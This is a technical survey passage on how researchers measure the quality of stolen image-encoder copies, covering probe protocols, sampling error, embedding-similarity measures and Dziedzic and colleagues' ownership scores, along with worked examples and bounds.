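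*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of encoders for pathology images, compares linear probes with small neural networks across 36 combinations of dataset and fraction of labels used. The table shows its results alongside those of Lehmann and colleagues.

| Comparison | Source | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe and k-NN, 100 encoders | Lehmann and colleagues | 0.60 |
| Linear probe and small neural network | *PRISM* | 0.85 on average |
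| Linear probes with different $C$, tested on images unlike the training images | *PRISM* | 0.71 on average |
| Frozen and fully fine-tuned encoder, segmentation, 10 encoders | Lehmann and colleagues | 0.69 |

Replacing a linear probe with a small network seems to matter less than replacing it with k-NN. Ledneva and colleagues found that their ranking of DNA encoders was stable under a non-linear probe. Under k-NN, an individual encoder's rank can change a lot. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, the linear probe scored 15.3 points higher than k-NN on average, and SwinV2-L had an average rank of 15.8 under the linear probe and 32.8 under k-NN. Even so, seven encoders were in the top ten under both methods.

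These figures are only partly reassuring for theft experiments. Rankings of many encoders include plenty of pairs that are far apart, which almost any protocol will put in the right order, but a successful copy is close to its target by design. The five best encoders in Lehmann and colleagues' classification results had mean scores within 1.2 points of one another, which is less than the average effect of changing the input scaling. When a copy scores within a point or two of its target, a different probe protocol could plausibly reverse their order. It is safer to tune the penalty separately for each encoder, using validation images, and to check whether the gap remains with a second type of classifier.

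### Sampling error

A test set is also only a sample of the images that a customer might have. If a classifier's true accuracy is $p$ and the $m$ test images are a random sample, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The copy that scored 76.9% on CIFAR10 was tested on 10,000 images, so the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.769 \times 0.231 / 10{,}000} = 0.0042$, or about 0.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 76.1% to 77.7%.

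The target scored 79.0%, so the gap is 2.1 points. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(u - d^2)/m}$, where $d$ is the gap and $u$ is the share of images that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If the classifiers made their errors independently, $u$ would be about 34% and the standard error 0.59 points. If $u$ were only 10%, the standard error would be 0.32 points. The gap is well beyond chance in either case, but finding $u$ requires comparing the classifiers image by image, because the two accuracies alone don't determine it.

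Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two encoders are equally good. Lehmann and colleagues found that the intervals of any two of their ten best encoders overlapped on a single dataset 73% of the time, and they warn against treating overlap as a test of whether the encoders differ. Their intervals were about ±0.7 points on a dataset with 5,400 test images and ±3.0 points on one with 993.

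The formula also assumes that the test images are new to the encoder, but in the CIFAR10 example the copy's 9,000 queries came from the CIFAR10 test set. If only the 1,000 unused images count, the standard error of the copy's accuracy rises to 1.3 points. The standard error of the gap would then be between 1.0 and 1.9 points for the two values of $u$ above, and a gap of 2.1 points would be weak evidence that the target is better.

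These calculations don't account for randomness in training. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a study of contrastive losses, trains five probes with different random seeds on each of four encoders, for 20 runs per setting. The spread in scores among probes on one encoder comes from fitting the probe, and any additional spread between encoders comes from training the encoder. A theft experiment can use the same design with few extra queries, because the researcher can train several copies on the embeddings she has already bought.

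## What agreement of outputs means

Researchers who compare a copy's outputs with the original's, image by image, call the result agreement or fidelity, but they don't all compare the same outputs. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports an accuracy and a "fidelity" for each stolen model, where higher fidelity means greater similarity to the original. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022), Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean matching predictions when they discuss classifiers and closeness of embeddings when they discuss encoders.

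The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which compares the vectors inside two networks, from functional similarity, which compares their final outputs on a task. Both apply to encoders, because an embedding is the encoder's output and also the input to a classifier.

A toy example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a target encoder returns two numbers for each of four test images. One stolen encoder returns the target's two numbers in reverse order, and another returns them with the second number doubled.

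| Image | Target | Swapped copy | Doubled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Dog 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Dog 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| Cat 2 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |

### Closeness of the embeddings

The most direct measures compare the two vectors for each image and average over $m$ images. The average Euclidean distance and the average cosine similarity are

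$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert f_t(x_j) - f_s(x_j) \rVert_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{f_t(x_j) \cdot f_s(x_j)}{\lVert f_t(x_j)\rVert_2 \, \lVert f_s(x_j)\rVert_2}$$

The swapped copy has an average distance of 2.12 and an average cosine of 0, so by these measures it has nothing in common with the target. The doubled copy has an average distance of 0.5 and a perfect cosine of 1, because doubling changed the length of two vectors without changing their direction. Liu and colleagues warn that a stolen encoder's vectors can differ substantially from the target's even when the cosine is perfect.

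Measured agreement also depends on the choice of distance. Suppose one copy gets four numbers of an embedding wrong by 1 each, and another gets a single number wrong by 4. The sum of the absolute errors (the $\ell_1$ distance) is 4 for both. The Euclidean distance is 2 for the first copy and 4 for the second, and the largest single error (the $\ell_\infty$ distance) is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

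If every vector has length 1, distance and cosine carry the same information about each image, since

$$\lVert a - b \rVert_2 = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(a,b))}$$

### Agreement of predictions

Prediction agreement compares the labels that two classifiers give. Sha and colleagues measure it as the share of test images on which two separately trained linear probes give the same label:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[g_t(f_t(x_j)) = g_s(f_s(x_j))\big]$$

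Suppose two classifiers each get eight images out of ten right. If they make the same two mistakes, their agreement is 100%, and if they fail on different images, it is 60%. Measuring agreement requires only the two classifiers' answers, not the true labels. But training the probes requires labels, so for encoders this measure always depends on a downstream task.

Klabunde and colleagues list several names for disagreement, including "churn" and "jitter". They also describe two corrections to it, one of which accounts for the classifiers' accuracy. Two classifiers with error rates $e_t$ and $e_s$ must disagree on at least $|e_t - e_s|$ of the images and can disagree on at most $e_t + e_s$ (or all of them, if that sum exceeds 1). The corrected measure is the position of the observed disagreement between those limits, on a scale from 0 to 1. With error rates of 21.0% and 23.1%, the limits are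 2.1% and 44.1%, so a disagreement of 20% becomes 0.43.

The other correction, Cohen's kappa, allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of predictions were unrelated. Suppose two classifiers inspect parts for defects and each answers "no defect" 90% of the time. Unrelated answers would match on 82% of parts, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

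A transferred probe, which is $g_t$ applied unchanged to the copy's embeddings, is a stricter test than two separately trained probes. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[g_t(f_s(x_j)) = y_j\big]$$

In the toy example, a probe that predicts "cat" whenever the first number is larger than the second gets all four of the target's embeddings right. It also gets all four right on the doubled copy, but none on the swapped copy. A new probe trained on the swapped copy would learn the reverse rule and get all four right. The researcher can replace $y_j$ with the target classifier's prediction to measure agreement instead of accuracy, and then needs labels only to train $g_t$.

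Stitching falls between these two tests. A researcher trains a small layer to convert the copy's embeddings before passing them to $g_t$. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways of training this layer. Direct matching makes the converted vectors as close as possible to the target's, while task loss matching makes the final predictions as accurate as possible. Direct matching is the better test of similarity for a stolen encoder, because a layer trained for accuracy can do part of the classifier's work, and a good result might then come from the labels rather than from similar embeddings.

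### Comparisons of overall geometry

Some measures ignore the position of each vector and compare how the images lie relative to one another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the best known. Put the target's embeddings in a matrix $X$ and the copy's in $Y$, with one row per image, and subtract each column's mean. In the form given by *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), linear CKA is

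$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives an easier way to understand it. Each encoder produces a table of inner products between every pair of images, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating all of an encoder's embeddings, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. It is 1 for the swapped copy and 0.86 for the doubled one, the reverse of the order that cosine similarity gives.

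Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$\min_{Q} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F$$

where $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. It is 0 for the swapped copy, because swapping two coordinates is a reflection, and 1.41 for the doubled copy. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also includes aligned cosine similarity, which applies the same best $Q$ and then averages the cosines.

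Nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local measure. For each image, the researcher finds the $k$ most similar images according to each encoder, then divides the number of images in both lists by the number in either. If the target's three nearest neighbours are images 2, 5 and 9 and the copy's are 2, 5 and 7, the overlap is 2/4.

The table gives the results for the toy example and what each measure requires. Every measure also needs both encoders' outputs on the same images.

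| Measure | Swapped copy | Doubled copy | Same number of elements? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2.12 | 0.50 | Yes | None |
| Average cosine | 0 | 1 | Yes | None |
| Agreement of separate probes | 100% | 100% | No | To train both probes |
| Accuracy of transferred probe | 0% | 100% | Yes | To train and score the probe |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.86 | No | None |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 1.41 | Usually | None |

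A new probe can undo stretching as well as rotation, and canonical correlation analysis, an older method, ignores both, along with every other invertible linear change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that no such measure is meaningful when the embeddings have more elements than there are images. With 2,048 elements and 1,000 images, a linear map can turn almost any set of embeddings into any other, so nearly all encoders would count as identical. The paper proposes CKA partly for this reason, and finds that it reliably matches corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points. That is useful for studying networks, but it also suggests that two encoders can have a high CKA when neither is a copy of the other, which is a problem for studying theft.

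Researchers disagree about which geometric measure is best. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA and canonical correlation often did poorly in its tests, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. Klabunde and colleagues compared rankings from a wider range of tests and found no measure that generally stood out.

Their survey also covers GULP, which connects these measures to linear probes. For any regression task, one can fit a regularised linear regression on each encoder's embeddings. GULP is the largest expected difference between the two regressions' predictions over all tasks up to a certain size. A formula gives it directly from the embeddings, without choosing a task or collecting labels.

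### The objection to a single task

Dziedzic and colleagues set out to measure the quality of stolen encoders without a downstream task. They argue that one task can't show how similar two encoders are, because it "reduces their high dimensional embeddings to single label representations". Two embeddings can differ greatly and still lead to the same label. They add that the result depends on the downstream data and how the researcher trains the classifier.

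The objection applies to prediction agreement as much as to accuracy, since both use labels. It is convincing as a point about similarity, but weaker when the question is only whether a copy is useful, because differences that never change a label may not matter then. Even without a downstream task, a researcher has to choose the images and decide how to prepare the vectors, and both scores that Dziedzic and colleagues propose depend on those decisions.

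They propose the scores in a paper mainly about a test of ownership. They want to know how good each copy is because a defence that fails to detect a very poor copy may look weaker than it is.

### The mutual information score

Their first score estimates how much one encoder's embedding of an image reveals about the other's. It uses entropy, $H$, a measure of how uncertain an embedding is before anyone sees it:

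$$I(f_t, f_s) = H(f_t) + H(f_s) - H(f_t, f_s)$$

The last term is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about both embeddings together. Suppose each encoder can return only four embeddings, all equally common, so that each encoder's output has an entropy of 2 bits. If the target's embedding always determines the copy's, the joint entropy and the mutual information are both 2 bits. If the two are unrelated, there are sixteen equally common combinations, so the joint entropy is 4 bits and the mutual information is zero. It doesn't matter which of the copy's embeddings goes with which of the target's, as long as the pairing is consistent.

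Real embeddings can take endlessly many values, so Dziedzic and colleagues estimate entropy from distances. For each of $N$ images they find $R_k$, the distance from its embedding to the nearest other embedding, and calculate

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\big[(N-1)\,R_k^{\,d}\big] + \log B_d + \gamma$$

where $d$ is the number of elements, $B_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. Embeddings that are further apart give a higher entropy. For the joint entropy, they join the two embeddings of each image into one vector with $2d$ elements and repeat the calculation.

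They then rescale the result:

$$S = \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

$I_{\min}$ is the mutual information between the target and an encoder with random weights, and $I_{\max}$ is the target's mutual information with itself. They keep the score between 0 and 1.

If all the encoders return $d$ numbers, substituting the entropy formula into $S$ cancels the constants and leaves, before capping,

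$$S = 1 - \frac{A(f_s)}{A(f_r)}, \qquad A(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \frac{R_{\text{joint},k}^2}{2\,R_{t,k}\,R_{f,k}}$$

where $f_r$ is the random encoder and the three distances are to the nearest neighbour among the joined vectors, the target's embeddings and those of $f$. $A$ is zero when both encoders place the same neighbour at the same distance from every image, and it grows as the neighbours come to differ. In practice, then, the score compares neighbourhoods. Reordering the elements of a vector changes none of these distances, so it can't change the score, just as it can't harm a newly trained probe.

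### The cosine score

The second score is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, averaged over images. Dziedzic and colleagues first centre the embeddings and scale them to length 1. Centring matters because embeddings often have a large part in common. Suppose the target returns (5, 1) for one image and (5, −1) for another, and a second encoder returns the same two vectors the other way round. The cosine is 0.92 for both images, which looks like close agreement. Subtracting the average vector, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1 for both. (The main text describes this kind of centring, but the appendix describes subtracting the mean of the elements within each vector, which can give a different result.)

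The absolute value turns that −1 into a perfect score, so an encoder that reverses the sign of every centred embedding counts as identical to the target.

The published scores don't quite seem to follow this definition. For vectors in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.018 for 2,048 dimensions. Dziedzic and colleagues report about 0.002 for their independent encoders of that size. The appendix gives averages without the absolute value, −0.002 and −0.0018, which are about the same size. They probably averaged first, letting positive and negative values cancel, and then took the absolute value. This would make the scores for independent encoders slightly too close to zero, but 0.018 would still be far below the scores for stolen ones.

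### Stolen and independent encoders compared

Dziedzic and colleagues calculated both scores for three target encoders. They used 20,000 images from each target's private training data, so only the owner, or someone the owner trusts, could do this. They made the copies with 50,000 queries for the two smaller targets and up to 250,000 for the ImageNet target. They trained the independent encoders on other datasets.

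| Target trained on | Mutual information, stolen | Mutual information, independent | Cosine, stolen | Cosine, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.39–0.78 | about 0.002 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.12–0.63 | 0.50–0.95 | below 0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.94–0.96 | 0.90 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.007–0.009 |

The cosine score easily separates stolen copies from independently trained encoders. This is expected, because thieves train their copies to return vectors close to the target's, while nothing makes two independently trained encoders use their coordinates in the same way. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that an independent encoder has learned anything different about the images.

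When the thief's queries came from the target's own training dataset, they probably included some of the scoring images. This overlap could inflate the scores, but it can't explain most of the agreement, because a copy of the CIFAR10 target made with STL10 images scored 0.92, close to the 0.95 of the copy made with CIFAR10 images.

Other distances give similar results, with one exception. After scaling, half the Euclidean distance was 0.33 to 0.55 for copies of the ImageNet target and 0.71 for independent encoders. With the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the copy made with SVHN queries and the independent encoder trained on CIFAR100 both scored 0.27, which contradicts the claim by Dziedzic and colleagues that every distance they tried can distinguish stolen from independent encoders.

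The mutual information score separates copies from independent encoders less well than the cosine score does. For the SVHN target, the independent encoders scored 0.90, only 0.04 below the lowest of the three copies in the table. A weaker copy made with 5,000 CIFAR10 queries scored 0.11, and one made with 10,000 scored 0.69, so no single threshold could sort these encoders correctly. The same two weak copies had cosine scores of 0.40 and 0.52, well above those of any independent encoder.

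Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the independent encoders score so highly because the mutual information is only an approximation. A simpler reason may be that good encoders place similar images close together, whoever trained them. The neighbourhoods of two good encoders should then overlap much more than either's would with a random network's. If so, a better estimate of mutual information wouldn't solve the problem.

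Both scores generally rise with the number of queries, but not always. When the thief queried the ImageNet target with ImageNet images, going from 30,000 to 50,000 queries raised the mutual information score from 0.76 to 0.91 but lowered the cosine score from 0.51 to 0.38. The temperature, a training setting, could differ between the two copies, which may explain part of the fall. Small differences in either score are weak evidence that one copy is better than another.

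### Altered vectors

A thief who sells embeddings from a stolen encoder can alter them first to hide where they came from. Dziedzic and colleagues used SVHN queries to copy the CIFAR10 target, then tried three alterations on the copy's embeddings.

| Alteration | Mutual information | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.504 |
| Changing the order of the elements | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| Adding zeros | 0.74 | 0.007 |
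| Linear transformation, such as scaling or adding a constant | 0.75 | 0.504 |

Centring and scaling undo the linear transformation, so the cosine doesn't change. Reordering is also easy for the thief, but it reduces the cosine to the level of an independent encoder. Mutual information differs by only 0.01 or 0.02 between rows, which is probably noise.

Aligned cosine similarity should solve the reordering problem. For vectors of length 1, alignment chooses the $Q$ that gives the highest average cosine, and one possible $Q$ puts the elements back in their original order. The aligned score of the reordered copy must therefore be at least about 0.50. But alignment would also raise the scores of independent encoders, because it maximizes whatever resemblance exists, so a researcher would have to measure those scores again with alignment before drawing a conclusion.

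Without alignment, high cosine similarity is good evidence that a copy was trained on the target's vectors, but low similarity could come from either an independent encoder or a disguised copy. Mutual information doesn't reliably distinguish the two. For the SVHN target, a reordered copy scored 0.94 on mutual information and 0.003 on cosine similarity, while an independent encoder trained on CIFAR100 scored 0.90 and 0.007.

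## What each measure implies about the other

Reordering the elements of an embedding destroys its cosine similarity to the target but can't harm a probe trained on the result, so a copy can have excellent probe accuracy and almost no embedding agreement. The reverse is much harder to achieve, because if a copy's embeddings are very close to the target's, probes on the two must behave alike. A short calculation shows how close the embeddings need to be.

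### From close embeddings to the same labels

Take a linear probe trained on the target's embeddings and apply it unchanged to the copy's. For one image, let $u$ be the target's embedding and $v$ the copy's, and suppose they lie at most $e$ apart. The probe ranks class $j$ above class $k$ when the gap between their scores is positive:

$$g_{jk}(u) = (w_j - w_k)\cdot u + b_j - b_k$$

Switching from $u$ to $v$ changes the gap by $(w_j - w_k)\cdot(v-u)$, because the constants cancel. The inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

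$$\big|g_{jk}(v) - g_{jk}(u)\big| \le e\,\lVert w_j - w_k \rVert$$

If the probe predicts $j$ from the target's embedding, and the score for $j$ exceeds every other class's score by more than this limit, the probe also predicts $j$ from the copy's embedding. Suppose the weights for "cat" minus the weights for "dog" are (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the two embeddings are 0.1 apart. The gap between the two scores can then change by at most 0.5. If "cat" leads by 0.8 on an image, the label stays the same, but if it leads by only 0.3, the label might change.

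Dividing the gap by $\lVert w_j - w_k \rVert$ gives the distance from the embedding to the boundary between the two classes. The label therefore stays the same whenever the target's embedding is more than $e$ from the nearest boundary. If every image's two embeddings are at most $e$ apart, the transferred probe's label can change only for test images whose target embeddings lie within $e$ of a boundary, so the share of such images is an upper bound on the share of labels that change.

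For vectors of length 1, the distance is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$. Dziedzic and colleagues report a cosine of 0.95 for one copy of the CIFAR10 target, which gives a distance of 0.32. The copy they made of the ImageNet target with house-number queries has a cosine of 0.39 and a distance of 1.10. At a distance of 0.32, the bound guarantees that images well inside their class keep their labels. It can't guarantee this for any image at 1.10 if the boundary passes through the origin, because no vector of length 1 is then more than 1 away from the boundary.

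Both cosines are averages. An average of 0.95 means that the root mean square distance between the two embeddings of an image is 0.32. The distance can be larger for some images, but it can be more than twice 0.32 for at most a quarter of them. Both cosines were also computed on centred and rescaled embeddings, so the bound applies only to a probe trained on embeddings prepared in the same way.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole error points towards a boundary. A typical error could matter far less. The ImageNet target's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, and a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction in that space typically has a component of only about 0.022 along any given line. A copy with a cosine of 0.39 returns 0.39 times the target's embedding plus an error of length 0.92. If the error's direction were random, an image 0.2 from a boundary through the origin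 would end up $0.39 \times 0.2 = 0.078$ from it, give or take 0.020, and would almost certainly keep its label. But a copy's errors are unlikely to be random, since a copy that responds wrongly to one photograph of a boat probably responds wrongly to others in the same way. When a copy's embeddings are this far from the target's, it's better to run the transferred probe than to predict its accuracy from the cosine.

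*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses this test, which it calls "cross-model linear probes", to compare embedding models. It compares the probe's accuracy on the second model with its accuracy on the model it was trained on, and treats a high relative score as strong evidence that the same linear boundaries work for both.

A new probe trained on the copy's embeddings needs a separate argument. The researcher could always reuse the target's weights, so the best new probe has a training loss no higher than theirs. Reusing them raises the loss on each image by at most the distance between its two embeddings times $R$, the largest of the lengths $\lVert w_j - w_k \rVert$. With $\bar{e}$ for the average distance over the training images, the lowest losses satisfy

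$$L_s \le L_t + \bar{e}\,R$$

This holds with or without regularisation, because reusing the weights leaves the penalty the same. So if the copy's embeddings are close to the original's, a probe trained on the copy is guaranteed to be able to reach nearly as low a loss as one trained on the original. The two probes can still make different predictions on individual images. The bound covers only the training images, but with enough labelled data, the losses on new images should also be similar.

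### Equal probes on different embeddings

The converse fails, and one line of algebra shows why. Suppose a copy returns $f_s(x) = A f_t(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, so that someone who knew $A$ could recover the target's embeddings exactly. Put the probe's weight vectors in the rows of a matrix $W$. Then

$$W f_t(x) + b = (W A^{-1})\,A f_t(x) + b = (W A^{-1})\, f_s(x) + b$$

Any probe on the target with weights $W$ thus gives the same scores on every input as a probe on the copy with weights $WA^{-1}$. Conversely, multiplying the weights of any probe on the copy by $A$ gives an equivalent probe on the target. The two sets of possible predictions are identical, so the lowest loss is the same and the probes that reach it agree on every image.

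The matrix $A$ can move the embeddings almost anywhere. If it reverses the sign of every element, the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value, for every image. As with the swapped copy in the toy example, a new probe loses no accuracy, but a transferred probe can do worse than guessing. A low transferred score therefore doesn't show that the copy is less useful.

The same freedom exists inside networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) studies networks with two linear layers, where the second layer can undo any invertible change to the first. It finds that two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with similar ones. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have much less of this freedom.

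Regularisation restricts probes too. The counterpart probe has a penalty of $\lambda\lVert WA^{-1}\rVert_F^2$ instead of $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$. The penalties are equal when $A$ is a rotation or reflection, so these don't affect a regularised probe either. Stretching affects it for the same reason as overall scaling. If a copy shrinks one direction to a hundredth of its size, the penalty for using that direction is ten thousand times as large, so the probe will usually not use it, even though the copy still contains the information.

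Standardising each element fixes this only if the shrunken direction lines up with a single element. Suppose two elements are nearly equal in every embedding and the useful signal is the small difference between them. Each element has an ordinary spread, so standardising changes little, and a regularised probe still needs large weights to extract the difference.

Stopping the training early has much the same effect as a penalty. Under plain gradient descent, if a direction is shrunk to a hundredth of its size, its contribution to the scores initially grows ten thousand times more slowly, so a probe trained for 100 epochs may barely use it. When there are fewer training images than embedding elements, a probe can usually separate the training classes perfectly. Larger weights then always lower the loss, so no best unregularised probe exists. Many probes fit the training images equally well,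 and which one the optimiser reaches can depend on how the copy stretched the embeddings. The equality is therefore exact for an ideal probe but only approximate for most probes that researchers train.

### A copy that keeps one task's directions

The copy in the argument above keeps all the information in the target's embedding, but a copy can also discard most of it and still match the target's probe score. Suppose the target returns 512 numbers and a linear probe sorts them into ten classes. Only the differences between the probe's ten weight vectors affect the probabilities, and these differences span at most nine directions. If a copy returns the target's embedding with everything outside those directions removed, the target's probe gives exactly the same probabilities on the copy, and no new probe on the copy can reach a lower loss than a probe could reach on the target.

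The accuracy ratio, the prediction agreement and the relative score of the transferred probe are then all 100%. If the target's embeddings vary equally in all 512 directions, the copy has kept 1.8% of the variation, and its average cosine with the target is about 0.13. The copy would do no better than guessing on a task that depends on the other 503 directions.

Adding more tasks helps, but slowly, because a probe with $K$ classes uses at most $K-1$ directions. The seven standard image datasets have 193 classes in total, so their probes cover at most 186 of the 512 dimensions. Training can produce something like this copy by accident, though no thief would build it on purpose, since he would need to know the test in advance.

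Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, observed this in knowledge distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. They used synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each also labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both, so a linear probe could read either from its embeddings. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the bird classes. Students trained with the usual loss, the KL divergence (which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ), matched or beat the teacher at naming the class, but on attributes they scored only slightly above the 3% expected from guessing.

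Other students learned to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The better of the two versions came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on attributes. Nielsen and colleagues made the same comparison on two other datasets. The table uses the mean canonical correlation (mean CCA), which is 1 when one set of embeddings is an invertible linear map of the other. The logit rows are for students trained on the squared difference.

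| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Teacher | 99.9% | – |
| | Student trained on probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | Student trained on logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR100 | Teacher | 54.0% | – |
| | Student trained on probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| | Student trained on logits | 49.3% | 0.76 |

On the synthetic data, accuracy can't distinguish the two students. Harmless rotation or stretching can't explain the low mean CCA of 0.58, because neither changes that measure.

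This result is surprising because exact agreement would have been enough. By a theorem that Nielsen and colleagues take from earlier work, if two such models give the same probabilities on every input, their embeddings are equal up to an invertible linear map. The theorem applies only when there are more classes than embedding elements, and when the embeddings and class weights vary in every direction. A ten-class probe on 512 elements has too few classes, as the nine-direction copy shows, and so does ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 2,048 elements. The experiments above had enough classes, but the theorem didn't cover them because the probabilities were close rather than equal.

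The trouble lies with very small probabilities. Changing one from 0.0001 to 0.000001 barely affects the KL divergence but changes the corresponding logit a great deal, and the embedding with it. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if no probability falls below $\tau$,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

where $d_{\text{logit}}$ is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logit vectors and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence. With 100 classes $\tau$ can't be above 0.01, so even in the best case the factor is about 8,500. A small difference in probabilities therefore allows a large difference in logits. Close logits, by contrast, do give a useful guarantee. If a linear probe can read some concept from the teacher, then a new probe can read it from the student with an extra loss of at most half of $d_{\text{logit}}^2$, times a factor that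 depends on the concept.

An encoder thief usually has the embeddings themselves, which are more like logits than probabilities, so the copy should lose less information than the students that learned from probabilities. The experiments matter more for judging the copy, because an evaluator who looks only at the labels for one task can't distinguish a copy that kept everything from one that kept only what the task needed.

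### An independent encoder with the same accuracy

Encoders trained independently can have equal probe accuracy. Suppose two firms separately train encoders, and a probe on each one tells photographs of apples from bananas with 95% accuracy. One encoder mainly represents colour, so its probe fails on green bananas, and the other mainly represents shape, so its probe fails on sliced fruit. The accuracy ratio is 100%, although neither encoder was copied from the other and their embeddings differ.

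Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested how often layers with dissimilar vectors are similarly useful. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. For each pair, they measured how well a simple map could reconstruct one layer's vectors from the other's. They also stitched the two networks together and divided the accuracy after stitching by the original accuracy. This ratio was almost always above 0.95 when reconstruction was nearly perfect, but it was also frequently above 0.95 when reconstruction was poor.

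Their explanation is that solving a task requires only the information relevant to it, so two networks can discard different irrelevant details and still do equally well. This evidence is indirect for encoder theft, because they trained stitching layers instead of separate probes, and all the networks learned from labelled images. Supervised networks are more likely than self-supervised encoders to discard information that isn't needed to predict their labels.

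Almudévar and Ortega also argue for measuring how well each set of embeddings predicts the other and reporting the lower score. For the nine-direction copy, the target's embeddings predict the copy's perfectly, but the copy's predict only 1.8% of the variation in the target's. A researcher who measured only how well the target predicts the copy would conclude that the two are the same.

### How far two accuracies limit agreement

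The limits that two error rates set on disagreement come from a simple count, which is easier to follow with accuracies. Suppose the classifier on the target has accuracy $a$ and the classifier on the copy has accuracy $b$. Let $r$ be the share of test images that both get right. They agree on all of those. The shares that each gets right add up to $a+b$, so if this exceeds 1 they must overlap by at least $a+b-1$. This gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, the classifiers disagree wherever exactly one of them is right. That happens on $a+b-2r$ of the images, and since $r$ can't exceed the smaller accuracy, the share is at least $|a-b|$. Together:

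$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|a-b|$$

Two classifiers that are both 57% accurate can therefore agree on anywhere from 14% to 100% of the images. The last column of the table shows the expected agreement on a ten-class task if the errors are unrelated and each wrong label is equally likely.

| Accuracies | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
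| 99% and 99% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% and 70% | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| 57% and 57% | 14% | 100% | 35% |
| 40% and 40% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

On an easy task such as handwritten digits, nearly any two good classifiers agree on almost every image, so high agreement adds little to what the accuracies already show. Agreement is most informative when both classifiers make many mistakes. For weak classifiers, the minimum possible agreement is a little higher on a two-class task than on one with more classes. With only two classes, classifiers that both get an image wrong must give the same answer, so two classifiers that are each 40% accurate must agree on at least 20% of the images.

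High prediction agreement implies similar accuracy on the same task, but the reverse inference is much weaker. If the copy and the target agree on 95% of inputs, their accuracies can't differ by more than five percentage points. With a target accuracy of 80%, the copy must score at least 75%, which is about 94% of the target's accuracy.

Accuracies for each class can narrow the range of possible agreement without further experiments. Suppose half the test images show animals and half show vehicles. One classifier gets every animal right and every vehicle wrong, and the other does the reverse. Both have an overall accuracy of 50%, so the formula allows any agreement from 0% to 100%, but applying it to each half separately gives an agreement of 0%.

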